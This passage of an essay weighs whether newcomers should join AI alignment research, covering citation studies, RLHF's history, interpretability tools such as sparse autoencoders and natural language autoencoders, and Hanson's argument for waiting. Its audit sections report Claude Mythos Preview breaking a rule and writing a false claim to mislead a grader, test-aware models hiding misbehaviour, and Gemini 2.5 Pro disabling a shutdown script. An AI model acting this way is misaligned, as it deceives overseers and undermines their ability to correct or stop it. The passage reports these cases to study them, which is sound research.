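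Newman found no first-mover advantage in research on adult neural stem cells. Papers there drew citations at about the same rate whenever they came out, because the topic belonged to a larger field that already existed. A newcomer to interpretability can therefore expect a first-mover advantage only if interpretability is a separate field, where people mostly cite each other, rather than a branch of machine learning. Newman also studied topics that had already grown. The first paper on a topic that never grows attracts few citations, and its author can't know in advance whether the topic will grow.

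A few late papers did well anyway. Compared with papers from around the same time, one from 2006 with only 63 citations stood out slightly more than the most-cited paper in the collection, which had 2,623.

Early papers become harder to displace as a field grows. Chu and Evans analysed 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects between 1960 and 2014, and estimated how the pattern changes with the number of papers a subject produces each year:

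| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Share of new papers that disrupt earlier work | 49% | 13% |
| Share of new papers that are highly disruptive | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% | 9 years | under 1 year |

A paper counts as disruptive here if later researchers tend to cite it without citing the work it drew on. The last row covers papers from 1980 that reached the top. In a small field, such papers gained attention gradually as readers found them in other papers' references, whereas papers in a large field usually rose at once or not at all.

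Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers who can't keep up with all the new papers judge each one by how it relates to famous ones, so authors learn to present their work that way. New ideas also arrive so quickly that they compete for attention, and none has time to spread through the whole field.

This gives a newcomer some reason to join alignment while it is small. But artificial intelligence was already among the ten largest subjects in the data, so an alignment paper competing for the attention of AI researchers in general faces the conditions in the right-hand column. Chu and Evans also could not rule out other causes. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, they consider the possibility that young fields try many approaches until they settle on a fruitful one, which then helps the field grow. They found that size had an effect beyond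 the passage of time. But if this explanation is partly right, some early work lasts because it was good, and publishing a mediocre paper early would help much less.

### What it costs to change direction

Path dependence also works through careers. Hill and colleagues (2025) studied millions of papers and patents and found a "pivot penalty", in which new work had less impact the further researchers moved from their previous work. According to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026), Hill's group traced the penalty partly to researchers leaving behind expertise, reputation and professional contacts in their old field.

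People at the start of a career have little of any of these to lose, so Xiang and colleagues looked at whether changing subject puts them at a disadvantage too. They analysed 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large public research university from 2013 to 2023, and measured how far each applicant's previous degree was from the programme. Among applicants with similar grades and backgrounds, an average-sized change of subject was associated with a 0.8 percentage point lower chance of admission, against a base rate of 15%. Students who had changed subject were also slower to graduate, with a graduation rate 10.7% lower at any given time. They published about as much as other students, and their papers were cited about as often.

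The admission penalty is small, equivalent to a drop of 0.06 points in undergraduate grade average. It may be smaller still for applicants with a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field. Xiang and colleagues estimated that such a letter removes about three-quarters of the penalty, though this result was not statistically significant on their main measure of distance. Physics graduates who want to move into interpretability therefore have little reason to be put off by their degree, and good reason to do a project with an interpretability researcher before they apply. Moving after ten years in physics would probably be harder. The same penalty also applies to leaving a field, so people who specialise in one alignment agenda will find it hard to move if the agenda fails, which gives them a reason to keep working on it for too long.

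The rise of deep learning shows how quickly established expertise can lose value. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in the decade before 2013. For each year, they scored how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones, from 0 to 100. After 2013, a score ten points higher was associated with 0.28 more papers a year but a citation rank 1.8 percentiles lower. The difference in citation rank was close to zero until 2015 and then grew. Researchers who had published the most, and those in long-standing teams, changed direction more slowly.

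The effect on citations is modest. When Bao and colleagues matched persistent researchers with similar but more flexible ones, the difference was about one percentile and not statistically significant. Still, the study weakens the case for starting early. If AI changes as much again, people who joined alignment years before the change may have little advantage over people who join just after it. Someone who starts now can reduce that risk by learning skills that would still be useful if methods changed, such as designing experiments.

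These studies all measure influence largely by citations, which measure how much attention research gets, not whether it made any AI system safer. An alignment paper might be cited thousands of times because it helps companies sell chatbots, or because other researchers keep correcting it.

### From backflips to chatbots

The best-known case of early alignment research reaching industry is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, and somebody has to specify what earns it. This is easy for a video game with a score but hard for a task like cleaning a table, and a badly specified reward can produce behaviour that earns a lot but that nobody wants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind gave this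 problem as one reason for learning the reward from people's choices instead.

A person watches two video clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment of a clip. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards for the two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is:

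P(clip 1) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

If two clips have equal total predicted reward, the person is predicted to have a 50% chance of preferring either one. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring clip to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Chess ratings are used to predict the winner of a game in much the same way. The program then practises to maximise the predicted reward, while the person compares new clips and the reward model keeps learning.

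A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour, though it would be hard to write a reward for backflips by hand. On a set of standard simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training with the true reward. Results on Atari games were mixed, and in Qbert the program never got past the first level with human feedback. Christiano and colleagues also found an early example of a problem that still concerns alignment researchers. When they collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies became very long.

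In 2019, OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models, with raters comparing pieces of text instead of video clips. In early 2022 the company used it to make InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that was better at following instructions. That November it released ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. Other companies also adopted RLHF, and a method first tested on games, robots and small networks became a standard step in training chatbots.

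### Did it make AI safer or just more useful?

On the favourable reading, people worried about misaligned AI gave the industry its standard method for steering models, which is to train them on human judgements, and made harder problems easier to study. Before 2017, many researchers thought human judgements were too expensive for this to be practical, so few were interested in what would go wrong if companies did it. Once the method worked, researchers could investigate its failures in real systems. Some proposals for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors also use a reward learned from human judgement. In one of them, two AI systems debate in front of a human judge.

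Critics see RLHF as a clear case of safety research speeding up capabilities. They argue that a model that does what people want is a better product, which attracts more investment and so leaves less time to make advanced AI safe. ChatGPT started a race between Microsoft and Google, and critics attribute most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, since GPT-3 had been available for over two years without nearly the same effect on the public.

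Defenders reply that ChatGPT also had a stronger underlying model and a free, simple chat window, and that training on well-written sample conversations would have worked nearly as well. Critics point to the chatbot Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in February 2023, which insulted and threatened some users. They believe Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Others blame poor training data, and the public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

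The size of the effect also matters. Soon after ChatGPT came out, one defender of RLHF estimated that the release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while a critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both had little evidence, but even the critic's figure is far below the two years that would be fatal in Soares's toy model.

Defenders also respond more generally to the charge that safety research speeds up capabilities. They argue that safety researchers are a small share of the people improving AI, so they probably cause a small share of the progress. They also argue that holding back a method that makes models useful might make progress more sudden later, when companies discover what their models could already do. The second argument is harder to apply to ChatGPT, because a product that draws new companies into the race may have effects that last well beyond the weeks of development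 time it saves.

### What would have happened anyway

The basic idea of RLHF was older than the 2017 paper. Christiano and colleagues cite work on learning from human ratings and rankings going back to at least 2011, and say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was to make it work with deep learning on much more complicated tasks, partly by asking people to compare short clips instead of whole performances. Companies that wanted to sell chatbots would have had a strong reason to try something similar. The method would therefore probably have been developed without the alignment researchers, but some months or years later.

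If companies would soon have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers deserve both less credit and less blame for it. Defenders can't make that argument and also claim that the industry owes its standard method to safety research. Critics who say that nobody else would have developed it for years have to accept that a small group of early researchers can change what the whole industry does. Having RLHF early was worth more than the method itself if safety researchers used the extra time to study failures that companies would have ignored.

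New researchers' work will probably make little difference either way if a company would soon pay for the same research without them. They can expect to add more on problems that RLHF leaves open and that bring in less money, such as how to train a model on questions its raters can't answer.

RLHF is also a poor guide to a newcomer's chances, since people tell its story because it succeeded. Other alignment researchers in the 2010s tried to write down human values formally or to define AI systems that avoid large side effects, but companies did not build their chatbots around either idea. If twenty research agendas had looked equally promising in 2017 and one had become standard practice, a student choosing among them would have had a 5% chance of picking it. Estimating the real odds would require listing the agendas of that time, including those that left few traces, and counting how many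 still affect how companies train AI. Even RLHF could have looked like a failure for a while, since an early attempt to use it on language models in 2017 was not promising enough to scale up.

### Influence without benefit

Research can also have a lasting influence and do harm. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* distinguishes whether a finding is valid from whether a field accepts it. It is a loss when nobody takes up a valid finding. An invalid finding does little damage if everybody ignores it, but it can misdirect grants, years of work and treatment if it becomes accepted wisdom. The paper's example is the widespread belief that stress is a major cause of stomach ulcers.

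RLHF could still be a poor direction for alignment. It rewards answers that raters approve of, which are not always true or safe, so a model can learn to please its raters or mislead them. Critics of prosaic alignment argue that such methods will break down on much more capable systems. If they are right, the success of RLHF has drawn researchers into repairing a method that will fail, and changing course will get harder as more people learn it. Defenders think the approach can improve, partly by having other AI systems help raters.

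The same risk applies to early choices in interpretability, such as many researchers' use of sparse autoencoders to break networks into parts. A newcomer who joins a popular agenda is likely to make it more popular, whether or not it is sound. Someone who tests the agenda's assumptions while the field is small may do more good, because fewer people have built their careers on the agenda and would have to change direction if the assumptions are wrong.

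## What newcomers can add in interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between researchers' understanding of AI models and the models' growing power. He thought systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for nobody to know how they worked. Programmers can usually explain what the ordinary software they write does, but a neural network's inner workings take shape during training, without anyone designing them. People who suspect a model of deception can question it and watch how it behaves, but a good deceiver would pass both tests. Amodei hoped for something like a medical scan that would reveal such problems directly.

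Amodei called it an ideal time to join the field because recent results had opened up many directions at once, and academics and independent researchers could pursue many of them without huge computing resources. That September, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also encouraged beginners to join. Nanda thinks interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone, because tutorials are plentiful, experiments on small models need little computing power, and researchers quickly find out whether an idea works. Nanda also thinks that 99% of machine learning researchers neglect it, though it is already popular within AI safety. Nanda recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, before trying anything more ambitious.

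One of Nanda's exercises gives an idea of the work. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at some point while processing a piece of text. The beginner collects a small model's activations on 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then takes the difference between the averages:

steering vector = average happy activation − average sad activation

Adding this vector to the model's activations while it writes should make the text more cheerful. The beginner can check this by having another model rate the text.

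Amodei also said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would bet strongly on a dependable scan for even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. It is too soon to judge that prediction, but there are now 20 months of results to compare with the 2027 goal.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Much of the optimism in 2025 came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers had been using since 2023 to break a network's activations into parts. Single neurons don't work well as these parts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. An SAE is a separate network meant to recover these combinations.

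1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activation *h* at one layer for each token (a word or part of a word).
2. The SAE converts *h* into a much longer list of feature values, *z*, most of which are zero. In Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, *h* contains 3,584 numbers, and the SAEs that researchers have tested on it have from about 16,000 to a million features.
3. The SAE then tries to rebuild the activation from the few features that are active. Each feature *i* has its own direction *d*ᵢ, and the rebuilt activation is *ĥ* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …, where *b* is a constant.
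4. Training adjusts the SAE to make two things small at once, the reconstruction error and the number of active features:

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The second term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. A feature is worth activating only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than λ. Suppose λ is 0.02. Training favours activating a fifth feature if it would cut the error from 0.30 to 0.25, but not if it would only cut the error to 0.29.

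This formula doesn't refer to meaning, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out. They usually have a person or another AI model read the passages where the feature is most active. Amodei mentions one feature for "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating" and another for kinds of music that express discontent. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. When its researchers strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so there seemed to be plenty left for newcomers to find.

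The formula also allows features that nobody can interpret. Two features that are each active on 5% of tokens incur the same average penalty as one that is active on 10% and one that is never active. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs learned features that were active very often and frequently seemed to mean nothing. They removed most of these by adding a penalty that grows with the square of how often a feature is active. SAE researchers at the time found many such flaws and fixed some, but could not easily tell whether the improved SAEs were any more useful.

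### The comparison with simple probes

One way to find out is to give SAEs a job that a simpler method can also do. A linear probe is a formula that predicts a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a prompt is harmful, from an activation:

chance of yes = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labelled examples. An SAE probe uses the same formula but replaces *h* with the few SAE features whose average values differ most between the yes and no examples. If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, a probe built on a few of these features should need less data and be less affected by coincidences in the examples.

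Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. For each dataset, they picked whichever method did best on a set of practice questions and scored it on new questions, comparing the results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe did best on the practice questions for 14 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on the new questions. SAE probes also gave no meaningful advantage when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other, and they did no better than an ordinary probe when some labels were wrong. They often did worse on eight datasets where the new questions differed in kind from the training examples (cartoon characters in place of historical figures, for instance). In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team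 called these results "substantially more negative" than its earlier ones.

Smith and colleagues looked more closely at one task, detecting harmful intent in prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's safeguards) that the probe had not seen in training. They scored each probe by the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on one SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 features could, but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

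They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations to check whether the SAE was losing relevant information. This probe scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The original SAEs were therefore discarding information relevant to harmful intent, even though they were trained to reconstruct activations accurately.

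In March 2025 the DeepMind team put fundamental SAE research aside for now, because of these results and similar ones from other groups. The team still thought SAEs had some use, but doubted that they would transform the field and suspected that it had over-invested in them. SAEs had helped the team find a flaw in its data. A feature for question marks separated harmful prompts from harmless ones very well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected the data, which probably improved the linear probe's score too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also uncover such flaws.

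Many people started working on SAEs while the agenda was new, and within two years one of its leading teams, at DeepMind, had moved on. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and later regretted measuring progress by reconstruction error and sparsity instead of by useful tasks. Newcomers who spent that year reducing reconstruction error probably had little lasting influence on AI safety, whereas those who checked whether SAEs beat a simple probe helped to redirect the field. That check required only open models, public datasets and a standard statistical method.

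Still, learning about SAEs was not necessarily a waste of time. Subhash Kantamneni, who was at MIT when the probing study came out, later joined Anthropic and became one of three joint first authors of its best-known interpretability tool of 2026. Researchers are also still finding faults in SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment that changed five features in the small model GPT-2 to try to switch which form of a verb it preferred. This never worked in 512 attempts with a standard SAE, and it worked on average 7% and 9% of the time with two modified versions.

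### From a planted objective to pre-release audits

Interpretability might be more useful when researchers don't know what to look for than in tasks like detecting harmful prompts, where they do. In an auditing game that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in the reward models used for RLHF. Four teams who didn't know this then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. Some of the successful investigators used SAEs, while others questioned the model or searched its training data.

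The game gave people practice at auditing, but it was weaker evidence for SAEs than it first appeared. The training data contained documents describing the reward-model errors, and ordinary semantic search was a good way to find those documents. A model that developed a bad objective by accident might have no such documents in its training data.

Later that year interpretability helped with a real audit. In Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, which could explain the fall. Researchers built a steering vector for awareness of being tested, much as in Nanda's beginner exercise, and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate then rose to about 8%. The vector may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, and subtracting that could have caused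 some of the increase. Even so, the result gave Anthropic reason not to take the 0% at face value. SAEs did no better than the simple vector at this task.

This is probably the best evidence for Nanda's claim that newcomers can learn useful methods with few resources. A beginner can practise on a laptop with a technique that Anthropic used on one of its leading models. But outsiders can't look at the activations of a closed model such as Sonnet 4.5, so they have to hope that what they learn from open models will also apply to closed ones.

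### Tools that turn activations into text

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two networks, both adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation *h* and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the following small:

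error = ‖*h* − reconstructor(verbaliser(*h*))‖²

If the verbaliser leaves out something important, the reconstructor has less information and its error rises. The two networks first train on summaries of the text that led up to each activation, because otherwise the verbaliser writes nonsense. At that stage they typically capture 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and by the end of training they capture 60% to 80%.

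Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned that the user's first language was Russian, even before anything in the prompt pointed to it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

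NLAs have also exposed more worrying behaviour. During training, Claude Mythos Preview broke an instruction not to use macros (small pieces of automation) and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The NLA descriptions mentioned a grader and portrayed the line as a way to mislead it, although the model's written output did neither. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that auditors now commonly use NLAs before release, and that NLAs revealed similar unspoken reasoning about a grader during the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

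Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also asked AI agents to find out what was wrong with the model from the auditing game. Agents with an NLA succeeded more often than agents with other tools. Some succeeded without access to the training data, so they could not have searched it for suspicious documents.

However, NLA descriptions can contain fabricated claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. The general theme of a description is more often right than its details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The auditors therefore used NLAs mainly to suggest explanations, which they then checked by other means.

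In one such check, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended with "grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference as a steering vector. This made the model end its second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the description had captured, if imperfectly, something that affected what the model wrote next.

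In August, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) reported a harder test in *Would this change your answer?*. They looked for odd behaviour that models show in ordinary use, then edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after they changed the names "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked an AI agent to read the original conversation and predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Access to an NLA, SAEs or a third tool that answers questions about activations did not improve the agent's predictions. The result held for two target models and three families of predictor.

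The tools affected the agent's answers, but they misled it about as often as they helped. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. The tools may still be useful for audits, because an auditor often needs a first idea of what might be wrong, whereas this agent already had a specific explanation to assess. But the same kinds of tool had helped in auditing games, where researchers deliberately plant the problem, so that success may not carry over to problems that arise naturally.

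NLAs may have the same weakness as SAEs, because both learn by reconstructing activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that a description can allow good reconstruction without reflecting what the model responds to. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar problem when they scored NLAs for the open model Qwen3-8B throughout training. All the scores rose early on, but two later fell even as reconstruction kept improving. One measured how well the NLAs named the methods behind the model's answers to mathematics problems, and the other measured how well they identified when a book was written. The NLAs may have replaced information that auditors want with information that is more useful for reconstruction.

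These results suggest that Anthropic is unlikely to meet its 2027 target. Interpretability has helped auditors find several problems, and it has advanced faster than people might have expected from the SAE results of early 2025. But auditors must still check it by other means, so it does not yet "reliably detect" problems, and without a list of the problems that exist, nobody can show that it finds most of them.

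The latest work shows what newcomers can add, at least with good support. Marco Bazzani and Adam Karvonen did these studies in the Anthropic Fellows Program, working with Anthropic researchers. Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs and also improved them by giving the verbaliser activations from many layers and from earlier in the text, and by ending training with a short phase in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The improved version did better on most of their tests and made fewer false claims. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged.

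### Solving problems or understanding the whole model

By late 2025 the field's leading researchers disagreed openly about what new people should do. That December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and had switched to "pragmatic interpretability". It was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and urged others to switch too. The team recommends starting from a goal that matters for safety, such as catching a model that is pretending to be aligned. Researchers then find a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that would show progress towards the goal, and try the simplest methods first.

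The team's best argument is that researchers easily fool themselves. Its SAEs' reconstruction error fell for a year, which felt like progress, but the team learned more from a comparison with a linear probe. In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems, which looked like an AI protecting itself. The researchers were able to investigate this without looking inside the network. They read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

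Critics reply that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody could have justified them in advance with a proxy task. The DeepMind team accepts that part of the field should work this way, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already do, because they enjoy it. As a compromise, it suggests exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task on which the findings make a difference.

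Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by making it print messages, each of which reveals only a little and which together can mislead. A proper debugger shows the programmer everything at once, including mistaken assumptions they did not know they had made. Full understanding should also stay useful for longer, because researchers who know why an alignment method works have a better chance of predicting whether it will work on a very different future system. If they know only that it works, they may get no warning before it fails.

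Gao also argues that ambitious work can be measured. Researchers can identify the parts of a network that they think produce a behaviour, called a circuit, then disable everything else and see whether the behaviour survives. A well-known 2022 study explained one simple language task with more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, using a slightly stricter test. However, they did this by training new networks with far fewer connections, so they have not yet explained an existing model this simply. On the strictest tests Gao can think of, every existing method scores exactly zero. Gao sees this as room for improvement, but acknowledges that few people want to write a paper with a stricter test that makes their results look less impressive.

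The most serious objection in the replies to Gao was that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even an answer to one narrow question holds only if nothing elsewhere in the network interferes. Such interference does happen. When researchers disable one part of a network, others sometimes compensate. The critic also saw little difference between Gao's approach and the pragmatic one if Gao would settle for good partial explanations. A supporter answered that pragmatic tools have a built-in limit, because a model trained to avoid setting off a detector may learn to hide the signs instead of changing its behaviour, whereas deeper understanding might be harder to evade. The supporter also thought people should judge a research direction by where it could lead in ten years. Someone who expects the deadline in 2029 has much less reason to accept that standard than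 someone who expects it in 2038.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability starts at the wrong level. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain behaviour neuron by neuron. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person could grasp might fill a kilobyte, about a billionth of the size. If such a short explanation captured everything the model did, the model wouldn't have needed to be so large. The explanation would more probably leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

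In an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability so far "roughly nonexistent" and list several disappointments. One technique from the 2010s highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, but a 2020 study found that the highlights barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but it vanished when they used a different dataset. A 2023 analysis of DeepMind's Chinchilla took months to identify the parts involved in one task, and those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

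*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to this criticism with examples of interpretability findings that led to better image classifiers and new language-model designs. These examples show that the research can be useful, but most of them made AI more capable, which is little help to someone who wants to make it safer. The pre-release audits, which came after Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, are a better reply because they show that a partial explanation can be enough to trace a fault to its source. It is less clear that they vindicate the mechanistic approach, since an NLA describes a whole activation without identifying what each neuron does, and a steering vector also works on patterns across many neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying models at this higher level, and say that related methods have made models more honest and harder to jailbreak. In practice,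 their advice is closer to DeepMind's than the title of their essay suggests.

The choice matters most for a second or third project, since the basic skills are the same. Someone convinced by DeepMind might take an unwanted behaviour in an open model and try to predict which prompt changes will stop it. This is affordable. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 on each investigation, and a cheaper AI investigator cut the cost by more than 90%. The newcomer could begin by reading the model's written reasoning, and try probes or an NLA only if that failed. DeepMind's team would not normally recommend GPT-2 for such a project, because GPT-2's quirks may not carry over to the systems that matter.

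Someone convinced by Gao would deliberately choose a model that small. They might find a circuit for one simple behaviour in a sparse network, disable everything outside it to see whether the behaviour survives, and repeat the test on a different kind of text, a check that the earlier claim about BERT failed. Gao thinks the circuits his team finds are often simple enough to understand fully in a day. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather a newcomer start by building a vector for a trait such as honesty and measuring how well it holds up against people trying to make the model lie.

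Many of these approaches need better tests. Bazzani and Mossing particularly want tests that resemble a real audit but have a known right answer, and a newcomer could build one without inventing a new method. Neuronpedia (2026) offers NLAs for open models online, along with the code to train new ones. In a small project, a newcomer could give a model an impossible clerical task, such as looking up a record with a broken tool, keep the cases where it makes up a result, and count how often the NLA's descriptions mention the fabrication. Bazzani and Mossing tried this, but their results varied too much between training runs to show which version of their NLA was better.

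## The case for waiting until the problem is clearer

A newcomer who had held off until 2025 would have missed the year that many interpretability researchers spent reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks much early work on AI risk will turn out like this, and that most people should wait. His case appears mainly in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) and in Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). It starts from what Ord called nearsightedness, and adds claims about money, engineering and the pace of innovation. (Some people would wait for a different reason, which is that AI systems may soon do the research themselves.)

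### Hanson's argument

Hanson agrees that AI will be a big part of the world when it arrives and will then deserve a good deal of effort. But he thinks people should leave most problems until those problems show up in a substantial form. By then people will know more and have more to spend, because money invested today can pay for far more analysis later. In his view, starting early needs a special reason, such as a decision that nobody will be able to revisit.

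He also doubts that people can do much about a system they have never seen. Engineers can plan for nuclear accidents that never happen because they have a plant design to work from. They go through the ways a strut could break or a pipe could burst, and change the design accordingly. Car crashes are even easier to plan for, because each one is small and there are plenty to learn from. Hanson compares early AI safety work to a group of people in the year 1000 whose job is to prevent nuclear war. They could not have done anything useful, and founding an academic field to help them would have been silly. A field is worth building only when it will take roughly as long to build as the time left until people need it.

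The 2022 essay applies this to losing control of an AI. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran an army and stopped obeying the government could do much more damage, but people have long experience of coups and of guarding against them. Hanson expects many competing suppliers to sell AI systems of similar ability, so rivals would limit the harm any one system could do.

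All this assumes that AI will improve gradually, or in Hanson's terms, that progress will not be very "lumpy". Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average but will arrive in a single unpredictable jump. It would then have a one in 200 chance of arriving next year, which Hanson accepts is high enough to justify starting now. If it depends on thousands of small advances instead, it might take 10% more or less time than expected, and people will see it coming. He thinks gradual progress fits the history of innovation better. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, for example, and the most-cited papers in every academic field account for only a small share of all citations.

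Hanson would still have between ten and a hundred people think about AI risk in general terms, partly so that someone can tell when it is time to do more. He worries about a larger movement because of what happened with space colonisation. Its enthusiasts have said for 50 years that its time has come, and the public may not believe them when it does.

### How much depends on the timeline

In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. When asked directly, AI researchers tend to say 40 or 50 years. Hanson put more trust in their estimates of how far their own specialism had come in the past 20 years, and extrapolated from those.

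A shorter timeline greatly weakens the financial argument. At a real return of 5% a year, money invested for a century grows about 130-fold, but it would not quite double by 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI. A shorter timeline also raises the chance of an early surprise. In Hanson's 200-year example, the chance of human-level AI within five years is about 2.5%, while Ord's figure for transformative AI over the same period is about 20%.

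AI Impacts told Hanson about researchers who assume that advanced AI will resemble current systems. He replied that he had no objection to their strategies if one granted that assumption, and that the whole issue was how likely such AI was within 20 years. Ord's median date falls well within the next 20 years, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts also see a substantial chance of AGI by then. Someone who accepts Hanson's reasoning and either forecast should now support a good deal of alignment research.

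The claim about concrete designs does not depend on a long timeline. Someone who expects the deadline in 2038 can still think that nobody will work out how to control a superhuman system before seeing something close to one. That person might reasonably wait, but only for a few years.

### What a three-year wait is worth

Suppose a research agenda chosen today has a 1 in 4 chance of being relevant to the systems that matter, and one chosen in three years has a 3 in 4 chance. Let *q* be the chance that the deadline comes before the later work is ready. Someone who starts today has a 1/4 chance of doing relevant work in time. Someone who waits has a chance of (1 − *q*) × 3/4. Waiting is better if:

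(1 − *q*) × 3/4 > 1/4, which means *q* < 2/3

So waiting is the better choice unless *q*, the chance that the deadline comes first, is above two thirds. If the later project takes two years, it will be ready in five years, and Ord's forecast puts *q* at about 1/5. The person who waits then has a 60% chance of doing relevant work in time, compared with 25% for the person who starts today. Even if *q* were 1/2, the person who waits would have a 37.5% chance.

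The result depends heavily on how much clearer the problem becomes. In general, waiting wins if *q* is below 1 − (chance of relevance now ÷ chance of relevance later):

| Chance of relevance if chosen now | If chosen in three years | Waiting wins if *q* is below |
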